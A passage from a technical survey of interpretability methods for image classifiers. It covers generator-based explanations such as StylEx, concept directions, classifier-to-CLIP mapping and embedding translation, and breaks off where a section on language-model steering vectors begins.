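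A classifier can even improve on edited faces while becoming less fair on real ones. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a classifier for blond hair. The researchers used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA photographs. Five people reviewed each result, and only 230 of 720 edits passed.

The ordinary classifier changed its answer on 10.3% of the edited faces. Training it to respond the same way to a photograph and its edited copy reduced this to 2.5%. But on the original photographs, the gap between men and women with the same true hair colour rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

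The reason was probably hair length. It differs between men and women in CelebA, but the edits were meant to leave it unchanged. Retraining discouraged the classifier from using features such as beards and jawlines, and it relied more on hair length. When Jung and colleagues edited only hair length, the ordinary classifier changed its answer 15.3% of the time and the retrained one 20.4%.

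## Training a generator to explain one classifier

The face tests in the last section could only cover attributes that somebody had thought of and that the generator could draw. A classifier that detects eye disease may depend on details that nobody has thought of and that the generator can't draw. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a generator to reproduce whatever a particular classifier responds to, then searches the generator for the changes that affect the classifier most. The classifier stays fixed, and its outputs replace concept labels. People name the attributes afterwards by looking at edited pictures.

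### Details that an ordinary generator leaves out

A GAN's generator can produce convincing images but leave out some kinds of image in the training data. When the StylEx team trained an ordinary generator on photographs of the retina, the disease classifier labeled all of its images "healthy". No direction in such a generator can show which signs of disease the classifier uses, because the generator does not produce those signs.

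Comparing a generated copy with the real photograph pixel by pixel barely penalizes the generator for leaving out signs of disease. Suppose those signs cover 0.1% of the photograph, and a copy without them is wrong by 0.3 at each of those pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The omission adds only 0.0003 to the average error over the whole picture. It changes the classifier's output much more, so StylEx also uses that output to train the generator.

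### How StylEx is built

StylEx starts from StyleGAN2, a generator that converts a code $w$ into a list of numbers, called a style, for each layer. StyleSpace is the space of all these numbers together. Earlier research found that a single StyleSpace coordinate often controls one visible property.

StylEx adds an encoder $E$, which computes a code from a real photograph $x$. This makes it possible to edit real photographs as well as generated ones. It also appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to the code, so the styles are

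$$s = A\,E(x) + B\,C(x) + b,$$

where training sets the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the offset $b$. Replacing $C(x)$ with the output for another class would shift the styles by $B$ times the difference. That shift is a direction for the whole class, and it would change every associated attribute at once. Showing the attributes separately requires a search through the individual coordinates.

The generator $G$ then makes a copy $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$, and training minimises

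$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}.$$

The first term rewards realistic images, and the second is StyleGAN2's usual penalty for keeping changes in the image smooth. The third compares the copy with the original in pixels, in the features of an image network, and in the codes the encoder gives them. The last term compares the classifier's outputs:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big].$$

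This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. If the classifier gives the original a 90% probability of disease and the copy only 10%, the divergence is $0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.76$. The divergence therefore heavily penalizes the missing signs of disease, which hardly affected the pixel error.

### The search for influential coordinates

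The search procedure, AttFind, takes a target class and a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes. It raises and lowers every StyleSpace coordinate in every image and records the change in the target class's score. AttFind ignores any coordinate for which both raising and lowering increase the average score. From the rest, it selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. It then removes the images in which this change had a large effect and repeats the search on the remaining images.

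Removing images prevents the search from selecting several versions of the same attribute. Suppose the target class is "dog", a large effect is anything above 1, and three coordinates change the dog score of four cats as follows:

| Coordinate | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping ears | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| Ear length | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.25 |
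| Open mouth | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.80 |

AttFind first selects drooping ears and removes cats 1 and 2. On the remaining cats, ear length averages 0.25 and open mouth averages 1.55, so it selects open mouth next, even though ear length had the higher average at the start.

To explain a single decision, StylEx can rank the selected attributes by their effect on that image or combine attributes until the predicted class changes. For one diseased leaf, three changes had small effects separately but together changed the prediction to "healthy".

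### Flipped decisions and recognisable attributes

The StylEx team tested how often changing up to ten attributes flipped each classifier's decision on 1,000 random images. They compared StylEx with AttFind applied to an ordinary generator and with an earlier method that selects the StyleSpace coordinates whose values differ most between classes.

| Classifier | StylEx (%) | AttFind, ordinary generator (%) | Earlier method (%) |
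|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Age of a face | 93.9 | 93.0 | 16.9 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2 | 58.2 | 14.6 |
| Gender of a face | 83.2 | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0 | 15.7 | 1.0 |

For faces, almost all of the improvement came from the search. An ordinary generator already draws glasses, beards and wrinkles, so training it with the classifier added less than one percentage point. That training mattered much more for leaves, wild cats and retinas, where the classes differ in finer details. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely flipped the classifier's decision, but changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images.

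A coordinate that flips decisions is a poor explanation if people can't tell what it changes. In a user study, participants watched two animations of one attribute, then picked which of two other animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right half the time. With StylEx's top six attributes, participants were right 96% of the time for perceived gender (78% with the earlier method), 98% for perceived age (85%) and 93% for cats and dogs (65%).

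For leaves, the two methods scored about the same in the user study, at 92% and 91%. People could easily recognise the earlier method's leaf attributes, but changing those attributes flipped only 14.6% of the classifier's decisions. A user study of this kind cannot replace the flip test, because people can recognise an attribute that hardly affects the classifier's decisions.

Other participants described what they saw in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age. All but one of StylEx's attributes had a word that appeared in every description, while fewer than half of the earlier method's did. This part of the study covered only faces, cats and dogs, because people can name their features without the expertise that retinal photographs require.

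### Eight medical classifiers and a panel of experts

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers. The table below gives each classifier's AUC, where guessing would score 50%.

| Images | Prediction | AUC (%) | Changes that raised the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 87.3 | Spokes in the lens, dimmer reflection from the retina |
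| Front of the eye | Poor blood sugar control | 70.2 | Paler eyelid margin, thinner ring around the cornea |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 79.1 | Fainter surface blood vessels, thicker eyeliner |
| Retina | Male sex | 93.9 | More visible vessels beneath the retina |
| Retina | Smoking | 70.8 | Wider veins |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 77.8 | Narrower arteries |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormality | 96.9 | Larger left ventricle, wider space between the lungs, different exposure |
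| Chest X-ray | Black race | 96.1 | More conspicuous bones, smaller upper lungs, lower collarbones |

Lang and colleagues aimed for classifiers with an AUC above roughly 80%, but four fell short, two of them by about ten points. A weak classifier can still have clear attributes, but we can learn less about the disease from them.

The generators had 5,952 StyleSpace coordinates. The researchers dropped the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes, and moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. They kept the coordinates that often changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15, and adjusted the cut-off by hand until about ten remained per classifier.

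A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed animations of the attributes. Some findings were already known, so they served as a check on the method. Doctors use spokes in the lens to diagnose cataracts, for example, and earlier research had linked smoking to wider retinal veins.

Interpreting others required knowing how the data were collected. The ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, so the doctors expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction, but it lowered the prediction instead. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

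To look for confounders, Lang and colleagues trained most of the classifiers to predict sex and whether the patient was over 60, in addition to the main task. The generator had to preserve all these predictions. The search still ranked attributes by their effect on the main task, but the researchers could also see how each attribute affected the other predictions. Thicker eyeliner raised the predictions of both low haemoglobin and female sex. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel concluded that the classifier was probably using makeup as a sign of sex.

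This check reveals a confounder but does not remove its influence, and it covers only the properties on the list. The classifier for abnormal chest X-rays had no such extra predictions, and exposure affected its output. (The paper is inconsistent about whether over- or underexposure raised the prediction.) The panel suspected portable X-ray machines, which give more variable exposure and are used at the bedside of sicker patients. Nobody tested this in the study.

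The choice of attributes for discussion may also have hidden some problems. The panel did not have time to discuss them all, so one expert in each field chose among them, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. An implausible change could be a generator error, but it could also be a shortcut in the classifier that a hospital needs to know about.

### Edits that satisfy only the classifier

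StylEx shows what changes a classifier's output, and both papers warn against reading its edits as changes in the true label. For example, adding eyeliner to a photo can make a classifier predict lower haemoglobin, but wearing eyeliner doesn't lower haemoglobin. This focus on the classifier is an advantage for finding shortcuts, which are features the classifier uses that aren't part of the disease.

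Joint training raises a more serious problem, because the classifier loss rewards the generator for any copy that gets the right output, whether or not the copy contains the real evidence. Suppose a classifier's disease score is $2\ell + 40p$, where $\ell$ is the amount of visible damage and $p$ is the strength of a faint pixel pattern that real photographs never contain. A diseased eye with $\ell = 1$ scores 2. A copy with no damage but with the pattern at strength 0.05 also scores 2, so its classifier loss is zero. The other loss terms discourage this but cannot rule it out, because the missing damage covers few pixels and the pattern is almost invisible. AttFind would then select the coordinate that controls the pattern.

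The method uses the same classifier to guide the training, select the attributes and count the flips. The 100% flip rate for retinas therefore shows that the generator can change this classifier's output, but not that it draws the disease correctly. The user study rules out attributes with no visible effect, but a coordinate could add both visible damage and a faint pattern, and the pattern could cause most of the change in the classifier's output.

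The generator probably does not merely exploit the classifier, because in the medical results it produced many signs that doctors already knew. That evidence does not extend to a new attribute, such as the pale eyelid margin. A separately trained classifier could provide a partial check. A stronger check would avoid the generator, for example by photographing the same people with and without eyeliner.

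### Directions from clustered counterfactuals

StylEx also looks only at single coordinates, so it can miss a concept that involves several. *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to look for directions that combine many coordinates.

They used a classifier of eight kinds of skin lesion and a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on skin photographs. For each training photograph, they let the classifier guide the denoising towards another diagnosis. The result is a counterfactual image, an edited copy meant to get a different prediction. An encoder turns each image into 4,096 numbers, and the method takes the difference within each pair, scaled to length one:

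$$d_i = \frac{z_i' - z_i}{\lVert z_i' - z_i \rVert}.$$

It then groups the differences for each target diagnosis by angle. The average of each group, again scaled to length one, is a concept direction.

The classifier helped to make these matched pairs, and grouping them replaces the names normally used to decide which pairs belong together. If half of the edits towards melanoma add $(1, 0)$, for irregular colour, and half add $(0, 1)$, for a blurred border, a single average would mix the two directions. Splitting the edits into two groups recovers each direction separately. But if every edit also adds a purple tint, both directions will include the tint.

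Something like this seems to have happened. Many of the directions added pink or violet, whatever the diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the tint could come from the diffusion model, from colour correlations the classifier learned, or from real signs of disease, but they did not test which. The eight directions for melanoma also had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with one another. If each direction were the sum of a shared component and its own component, all orthogonal to one another, the shared component would account for 68% of its squared length.

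For the six directions presented in detail, moving a test image along the direction raised the probability of the target diagnosis in 70% to 85% of cases. These percentages count any increase, however small, even if the classifier's decision stayed the same, so a direction with no consistent effect could score around 50%. Even with the best direction chosen for each image, the probability rose by an average of only 4 percentage points for squamous cell carcinoma, compared with 41 for benign keratosis.

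The method needs less storage than its predecessor, which changed one coordinate at a time. It also found the directions for melanoma in 15 minutes instead of 80. However, making the counterfactual images took more than 40 hours with either method, so the total time hardly changed. The directions resemble signs described in the dermatology literature, but no dermatologist checked them.

### Moving past the classifier's own boundary

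*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difference between changing a prediction and changing the true class. It also keeps an existing generator and trains only a small network that moves the generator's latent codes, so each new classifier does not need its own generator. Training a generator took eight days on four specialised chips in the medical study.

The technique is called flow matching. Let $z_0$ be random noise and $z_1$ the code of an image that the classifier puts in class $c$. For a time $t$ between 0 and 1, the point $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$ lies on a straight line between them. The network $v$ learns which way to move from such points by minimising

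$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(t, z_t, c) - (z_1 - z_0) \big\rVert^2.$$

Following $v$ forwards turns noise into a code typical of class $c$, and following it backwards does the reverse. To edit an image, the method follows $v$ backwards using the image's current class, which should remove what is typical of that class, and then forwards using the target class. It does this in small steps, so the image keeps much of its original character.

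The result can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose the codes of classes A and B are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The forward flow takes $z_0$ to $\mu_c + \Sigma^{1/2} z_0$, so a full backward and forward pass turns a code $z$ into

$$z + \mu_B - \mu_A.$$

This is the difference of means, with the classifier supplying the labels, so confounders leak into it in the same way.

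The classifier only has to supply labels, so a person could supply them instead. Cao and colleagues simulated a human labeler by having CLIP label 20,000 generated faces as smiling or not. With 20 steps, 99.3% of edits got the intended label.

Their most informative test used photographs of galaxies. They trained a weak classifier on 20% of the data and a strong one on all of it, with accuracies of about 81% and 85%. They then edited galaxies to change the weak classifier's decision. The weak classifier gave 98% of the edited images the target label, but the strong one gave that label to only 47%. This is the best direct evidence here that an edit can flip a classifier's decision without convincingly changing the class of the image.

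To make larger edits, the method continues after the prediction flips and takes slightly longer steps forwards than backwards. With 25 such steps, the strong classifier agreed on 82% of the galaxies. Cao and colleagues had used that classifier to choose the step sizes, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. The edited pictures also differed about twice as much from the originals on a measure of visual difference. Larger edits show more clearly what the target class looks like, but are less useful for seeing which small change flips the classifier's decision.

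The edited galaxies also served as extra training data. Adding the ordinary edits to the small training set lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, and adding the extended ones raised it to 82.4%. Training on all the real photographs gave 85.3%.

### A classifier built to be taken apart

Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, change the classifier instead of adding an explanation to a finished one. Their classifier reads the layers of a fixed image encoder through 144 learned concepts. Each concept $u$ has a presence $g_u(x)$ between 0 and 1 and adds evidence for class $k$ through a weight $W_{uk} \geq 0$. The concepts are then grouped into four to six axes. When each concept belongs to one axis, the score for class $k$ is

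$$\ell_k(x) = \sum_{j} \underbrace{\sum_{u \in \text{axis } j} g_u(x) W_{uk}}_{\text{evidence from axis } j} + b_k.$$

Each axis has two poles with contrasting concepts, such as immature and mature blood cells. The score is exactly the sum of the evidence from the axes and a fixed offset. Any way of dividing up the concepts would add up exactly, so an exact sum doesn't make an axis meaningful. Training therefore also favors axes that are distinct, that each contribute to the score, and that recur when training is repeated.

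A generator shows what each axis means by moving an image along it. The generator receives the image's positions on the axes but is trained without class labels or class scores, so it isn't directly rewarded for matching the classifier's output, although the axes still come from the classifier's concepts.

Huang and colleagues also checked some of the edits with a separate model that estimates the maturity of blood cells from the features of another image network. One step along the maturity axis, equal to one standard deviation within a class, changed the estimate by 0.36 for cells from blood and 0.26 for cells from bone marrow. Estimates for real cells one step apart differed by 0.33 and 0.30, respectively. Edits of the same size in random directions changed the estimate by at most 0.07. StylEx lacked this check. The edits passed it, but it covered only 164 images and one kind of attribute.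 Clinicians have not yet judged the edits without knowing what they were meant to show.

The axes can also reveal shortcuts. In one test, the researchers drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training data and 5% of the other lesions. One pole of one axis carried 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma. When the dot appeared on the other lesions instead, removing that axis raised accuracy from 58% to 78%. Removing the axis resembles projecting out an artefact's direction, as in the earlier section on shortcuts, but learning the axis required no labels for which images had the dot.

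To identify real shortcuts, they did have to compare the axes with records of how each image was taken. Two axes of the chest X-ray classifier tracked whether the X-ray came from a portable machine at the bedside. The classifier had an AUC of 88% when this cue pointed to the right answer and 66% when it pointed to the wrong one. The panel in the medical study had suspected a similar shortcut in a different classifier, and here the records made it possible to measure one. Three other suspicious axes had little effect on the predictions.

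Naming the axes also took outside data. A model trained on medical images and text compared the images at each end of an axis with a fixed list of clinical terms, and the researchers used existing annotations to exclude terms that the model could not recognise reliably. The researchers could check five of the names against dermatologists' markings on separate skin photographs, and four agreed. The fifth name belonged to an axis that mainly reflected whether a doctor had removed the lesion for examination.

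## Linking a classifier to language through shared images

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) start from concept names in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, whereas the methods in the last section first find what a classifier responds to and then look for a name. They run the same unlabelled images through a classifier and CLIP, and fit a linear map between the two sets of codes. CLIP's text encoder then supplies a vector for any phrase, such as "red food" or "in a tree". This method needs only one map per classifier, while a CAV needs new example images for every concept.

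### One map for every phrase

Let $a(x)$ be the classifier's activations for image $x$ in the layer before the output, and $c(x)$ the code that CLIP gives the same image. With both models fixed, Moayeri and colleagues choose the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert W a(x) + b - c(x) \rVert^2.$$

The images are ImageNet's training photographs without their labels, and a random fifth of them was roughly enough. The map is linear because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the activations.

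The vector $t$ for a phrase is the average of CLIP's text codes for that phrase inserted into several templates, such as "a photo of". The cosine similarity between $W a(x) + b$ and $t$ measures how strongly the classifier's activations for $x$ express the phrase.

This is closely related to using CLIP as an attribute classifier. Suppose a researcher gave each image the score $t \cdot c(x)$ and fitted a least-squares regression to predict that score from $a(x)$. Least squares fits each coordinate of $c(x)$ separately, and its prediction of a weighted sum of coordinates is the same weighted sum of those separate predictions, so the regression weights would be exactly $W^\top t$. Apart from the rescaling that turns a dot product into a cosine, Text-to-Concept runs this regression for all phrases at once.

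The concept labels are thus replaced by CLIP's scores, which CLIP learned to produce from captions written by people. The vector $W^\top t$ is a decoding direction, so it may differ from what the concept adds to the activations.

### How well the map works

Moayeri and colleagues tested such maps by converting a first model's activations into a second model's space and applying the second model's output layer. They divided the resulting accuracy by the second model's own accuracy and called the ratio retained accuracy. It was high for many pairs of models, including pairs with CLIP as the second model, even when the two models differed in architecture and training. It sometimes exceeded 100% when the first model was a supervised vision transformer.

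The map can retain high accuracy without faithfully reproducing the target's codes, because the output layer needs only the part that separates ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In many pairs, the map explained over 60% of the variance in the target's codes, which can still leave a large share unexplained.

The team also classified images by choosing the class name most similar to the mapped activations. Vision transformers trained without labels sorted photographs into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Most models barely beat guessing on digits, which matter little for recognising ImageNet's objects. Most models beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had only 11 images, one plain patch per colour.

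RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes, has labels for 28 attributes, which allow a direct check of the similarity scores. Scores from a ResNet-50 predicted these attributes with an average AUC of 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. The scores predicted object parts best and colours worst.

Moayeri and colleagues then trained a linear layer to predict the class from the 28 similarity scores alone. This concept-based classifier was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that used the true attribute labels. Each class score is a sum of contributions from named concepts, so errors are easy to inspect. In one case the classifier mistook a truck under a blue sky for a ship, and "blue" was the concept that favoured "ship" most.

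The 93.8% accuracy is limited evidence that the similarity scores measure the individual concepts, because scores for 28 unrelated phrases might also predict the class well. A similarity score carries more information than a yes-or-no label, and these scores came from a network already trained to separate ImageNet's classes. Moayeri and colleagues did not report a comparison with unrelated phrases.

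They also translated in the other direction, from vectors to words. A classifier's output layer has one weight vector per class. They mapped these vectors into CLIP's space and used the mapped vectors to guide GPT-2, a language model, to produce one word for each class. Workers on Mechanical Turk compared each word with pictures of the class.

| Judgement of the word (% of answers) | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer | Self-supervised transformer |
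|---|---|---|---|
| Describes something common in the pictures | 95.1 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| Describes the main object or a similar one | 88.4 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| Describes the main object | 71.4 | 69.5 | 60.5 |

The paper's main text reports the first row as success in over 92% of cases. That standard is lenient, because a word can count as a success without describing the class. For the self-supervised transformer, the word for "water tower" was "freeway" and the word for "American alligator" was "Florida". Such words could reflect a shortcut in the classifier, but they could also come from associations in CLIP or GPT-2.

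### Why the reverse map is worse

A map from CLIP to the classifier would place a phrase directly among the classifier's activations, as a CAV does. Moayeri and colleagues found that this worked less well than the reverse, and retained accuracy was also lower when CLIP was the source. They suggest this is because CLIP's codes have too few dimensions. Their CLIP model has 512, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in the layer before the output.

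For example, suppose a classifier has three independent units with equal variance, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and CLIP's code is $(a_1, a_2 + a_3)$. The map from the classifier to CLIP is exact, because it only has to add $a_2$ and $a_3$. The reverse map is not exact, because many pairs of values have the same sum, and the best linear estimate of each unit is half the sum.

The forward map has a drawback too, because it discards the difference $a_2 - a_3$. If the classifier's decision depends on that difference, no phrase can describe the reason. When the map takes 2,048 units to 512 dimensions, at least 1,536 independent directions in the classifier's space have no effect on the mapped code. This could be a serious problem for medical classifiers, which may rely on signs that ordinary captions rarely mention.

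How the map is trained also affects which concepts it preserves. Moayeri and colleagues also tried using ImageNet's labels, training the map to match each image with the text vector of its class name. Averaged over four models, this raised accuracy by about 5 points on tasks similar to ImageNet but lowered it by about 11 points on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures and hair colour.

### Errors that come from CLIP

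The regression also reproduces CLIP's mistakes, just as InterFaceGAN's directions reproduced those of its attribute classifier. For example, if many captions that mention stripes belong to images of zebras on grass, CLIP's score for "striped" may also rise for images of grassland. A class that depends only on grassland would then appear sensitive to stripes.

Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignored negation. So to find orange cats that were not indoors, they scored images separately for "cat", "orange" and "indoors", and kept those with a low "indoors" score.

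Another difficulty is that CLIP's text codes and image codes lie in separate regions of the shared space. Write an image code as $\mu_I + i$ and a text code as $\mu_T + t$, where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ are the averages of each kind. Their dot product is

$$\mu_I \cdot \mu_T + i \cdot \mu_T + \mu_I \cdot t + i \cdot t.$$

Only the last term compares the image's content with the phrase's. The second term gives some images a higher score for every phrase, and the third gives some phrases a higher score for every image. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) subtracts both averages and rescales the vectors before comparing them. This requires a large set of images and a list of common words, but no labels.

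### Phrases for what drives the prediction

Even a perfect map would show only that a concept can be read from the activations. A photograph of a cat on cushions will match the word "cushions" whether or not the classifier uses them. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses this example to introduce TEXTER, which tries to isolate the evidence for a prediction before describing it in words.

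TEXTER first estimates how much each unit contributes to the class score and selects the top six. It then generates a "concept image" that strongly activates those units, runs it through the classifier and maps the activations into CLIP's space. A language model and a vision-language model wrote about 130 phrases for each class, and the explanation consists of the predicted class's phrases that are closest to the mapped activations. For the cat, TEXTER chose "whisker spots".

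Concept images made from a vision transformer's raw units were poor, and the classifier assigned them the original class only 11% of the time. Using sparse autoencoder features instead raised this to 99%. For a self-supervised ResNet-50, the same change lowered the rate from 79% to 48%, so concept images are not equally reliable for all networks.

In the main evaluation, TEXTER's phrases matched the concept images better than Text-to-Concept's. This is unsurprising because TEXTER chooses phrases for their similarity to those images. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photographs instead, Text-to-Concept did better on all five networks.

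A less circular test used a segmentation model to find the region each phrase described, then gradually deleted that region and tracked the class score. A bigger drop means the region mattered more. TEXTER's phrases gave average scores 0.02 to 0.05 lower than Text-to-Concept's. Text-to-Concept's phrases did about as well as random choices from the same list, which is good evidence that similarity alone is a poor guide to what a classifier uses. The test can't distinguish phrases that cover the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

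The same team's next method, FaithTrace, works without concept images. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, find the direction in the classifier's own space that most quickly increases the similarity to a phrase:

$$v_t(x) = \nabla_a \cos\big(W a(x) + b,\; t\big).$$

FaithTrace scales $v_t$ to length one and computes its dot product with the gradient of the class score. This is the sensitivity used in TCAV, except that a phrase defines the concept instead of example images, and each photograph has its own direction. FaithTrace returns the phrases with the highest sensitivity.

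In a test with a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the top phrase had a negative influence on the class score in 4% of cases with FaithTrace, 25% with TEXTER and 39% with Text-to-Concept. FaithTrace was almost certain to do best, because it selects phrases by the same quantity that the test measures. The Text-to-Concept result is more informative because it shows that phrases chosen by similarity often pointed away from the predicted class.

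Random phrases from the list had a negative influence 86% of the time, which is odd because the descriptions were written to fit the class. The gap between text and image codes may be the cause, because FaithTrace's formula does not subtract the averages. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, the mapped image code is $(1, 0, 0)$, and two phrases with opposite meanings have the codes $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$. The second coordinate is the same for all text. If the class score has the gradient $(0, -1, 1)$, the influences are $-0.2$ and $-1.4$. Both are negative, although the first phrase describes something that raises the score. Without the shared coordinate, the dot products would be $0.6$ and $-0.6$. The first phrase ranks higher in both cases, so FaithTrace could still choose the right phrase even if the sign is unreliable.

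Yamauchi and colleagues also took larger steps along each direction, and FaithTrace's phrases again changed the classifier's confidence most. They checked the directions themselves by generating images to match the shifted activations. The image for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feather-like shapes, though this evidence consists of a few examples.

The method may be most useful for explaining errors. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, Text-to-Concept's explanation was "bird in motion", while FaithTrace's was "wetland habitat". Most of the heron photographs in the training data show wetlands, so the classifier may have used the background as a shortcut. Editing the background of the jay photograph would test this directly.

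### Erasing concepts and mapping back

Canizales and colleagues remove concepts entirely instead of taking a step along them. They map a classifier's activations into CLIP's space, erase some concepts, return to the classifier's space through a second linear map, and check whether the prediction changes. They look for two kinds of explanation:

- A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.
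- An **abductive explanation** is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased.

For some pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction.

One of their erasure methods finds the code closest to the original that has a dot product of zero with each erased concept and an unchanged dot product with every other concept. For example, let the code be $(1, 1)$, and let the vectors for "harbour" and "boat" be $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting out "harbour" gives $(0, 1)$, which also lowers the dot product with "boat" from 1.4 to 0.8. Their method gives $(0, 1.75)$, which keeps the dot product with "boat" at 1.4.

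A vocabulary of 300 concepts has $2^{300}$ subsets, so fully checking an abductive explanation is impossible. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original class. When they tested the assumption by restoring random concepts, the prediction held in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the classifier and the group of images, so an abductive explanation is only probably sufficient. Their contrastive explanations do not depend on the assumption.

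In most of the groups studied, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images, and explanations with one or two concepts usually covered the most. Some explanations were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the five most common for satellite pictures of annual crops. If erasing a direction changes the prediction, that direction matters to the classifier, but the word attached to it can still be wrong.

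The second map runs from CLIP back to the classifier, the direction that had worked less well for Moayeri and colleagues. Canizales and colleagues checked it using CAVs fitted to labelled images. Mapping to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything lowered the average CAV score for "horns" from 0.77 to 0.65 in a ResNet-18, but from 0.99 to 0.44 in VGG19, whose layer has 4,096 units. Erasing "wheels" lowered the score for wheels from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing "ears" also lowered it, to 0.84, so much of the drop was not specific to wheels. Finding these problems required labelled images, although the method finds its concepts without them.

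### Translation without shared inputs

All of these methods need both models to process the same images. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for shared inputs for text encoders, which turn passages of text into vectors. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two encoders' spaces from two sets of vectors that represent entirely different texts.

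The translator is trained to produce vectors that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and to return each vector to its starting point when translating it to the other space and back. It could meet both conditions while swapping texts about cats with texts about dogs, as long as it swapped them again on the way back. Training therefore also penalizes changes in the similarities between texts.

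Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, uses a simpler method that shows why similarities can replace pairs. It groups each encoder's vectors into clusters and compares the clusters within each space. Suppose the first space has clusters for law, medicine and sport, with similarities of 0.6 for law and medicine, 0.3 for medicine and sport, and 0.1 for law and sport. In the second space, the similarities are 0.58 for clusters 1 and 2, 0.31 for clusters 2 and 3, and 0.12 for clusters 1 and 3. The best match is law with 1, medicine with 2 and sport with 3. In general, if $S^A$ and $S^B$ contain the two sets of similarities, the method looks for the matching $\pi$ that maximises

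$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

Dar uses the matched clusters as landmarks to find approximate pairs of texts, fits a linear map to these pairs, then repeatedly finds better pairs and refits the map. The method used about 60,000 texts and an ordinary processor, and performed at least as well as vec2vec.

If all three similarities were equal, every matching would fit equally well. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data. The method avoids it only because some pairs of real texts are more similar than others.

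Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages per encoder and tested it on 20 ordered pairs of encoders. For each translated vector, they checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the vector of the same text. In six pairs, the two spaces were so similar that untranslated vectors matched almost perfectly. In the other 14, untranslated vectors almost never matched, while vec2vec's translations matched 82% to 100% of the time.

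These results were for questions and encyclopedia text similar to the training data. On medical records, one translator's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%, and another's from 84% to 1%. Paired texts are unnecessary only if the two collections are similar enough, and vec2vec also assumes that both are in the same language.

Unpaired translation would help little in naming a classifier's concepts, because anyone who can run the classifier can get paired vectors by passing the same photographs through it and CLIP. It helps most when only stored vectors are available, as in a leaked database. Translation alone also doesn't supply names, so Jha and colleagues get them by comparing the translated vectors with the second encoder's vectors for words such as topic names. They still needed paired vectors to measure the accuracy of the translations, including the drop to 1%.

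## Steering a language model with contrasting texts

Anyone can make aligned data for a language model by writing two texts, one that expresses a concept and one that does not. The difference between the activations they produce gives a direction, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs changes what the model writes, without any training. Ideally the texts would differ only in the concept, but in practice they nearly always differ in other ways too, and those differences end up in the vector.

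### From two prompts to a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer has an activation vector for every token. The steering vector at layer $l$ is the familiar difference of means,

$$\delta_l = \mu_l^+ - \mu_l^-,$$

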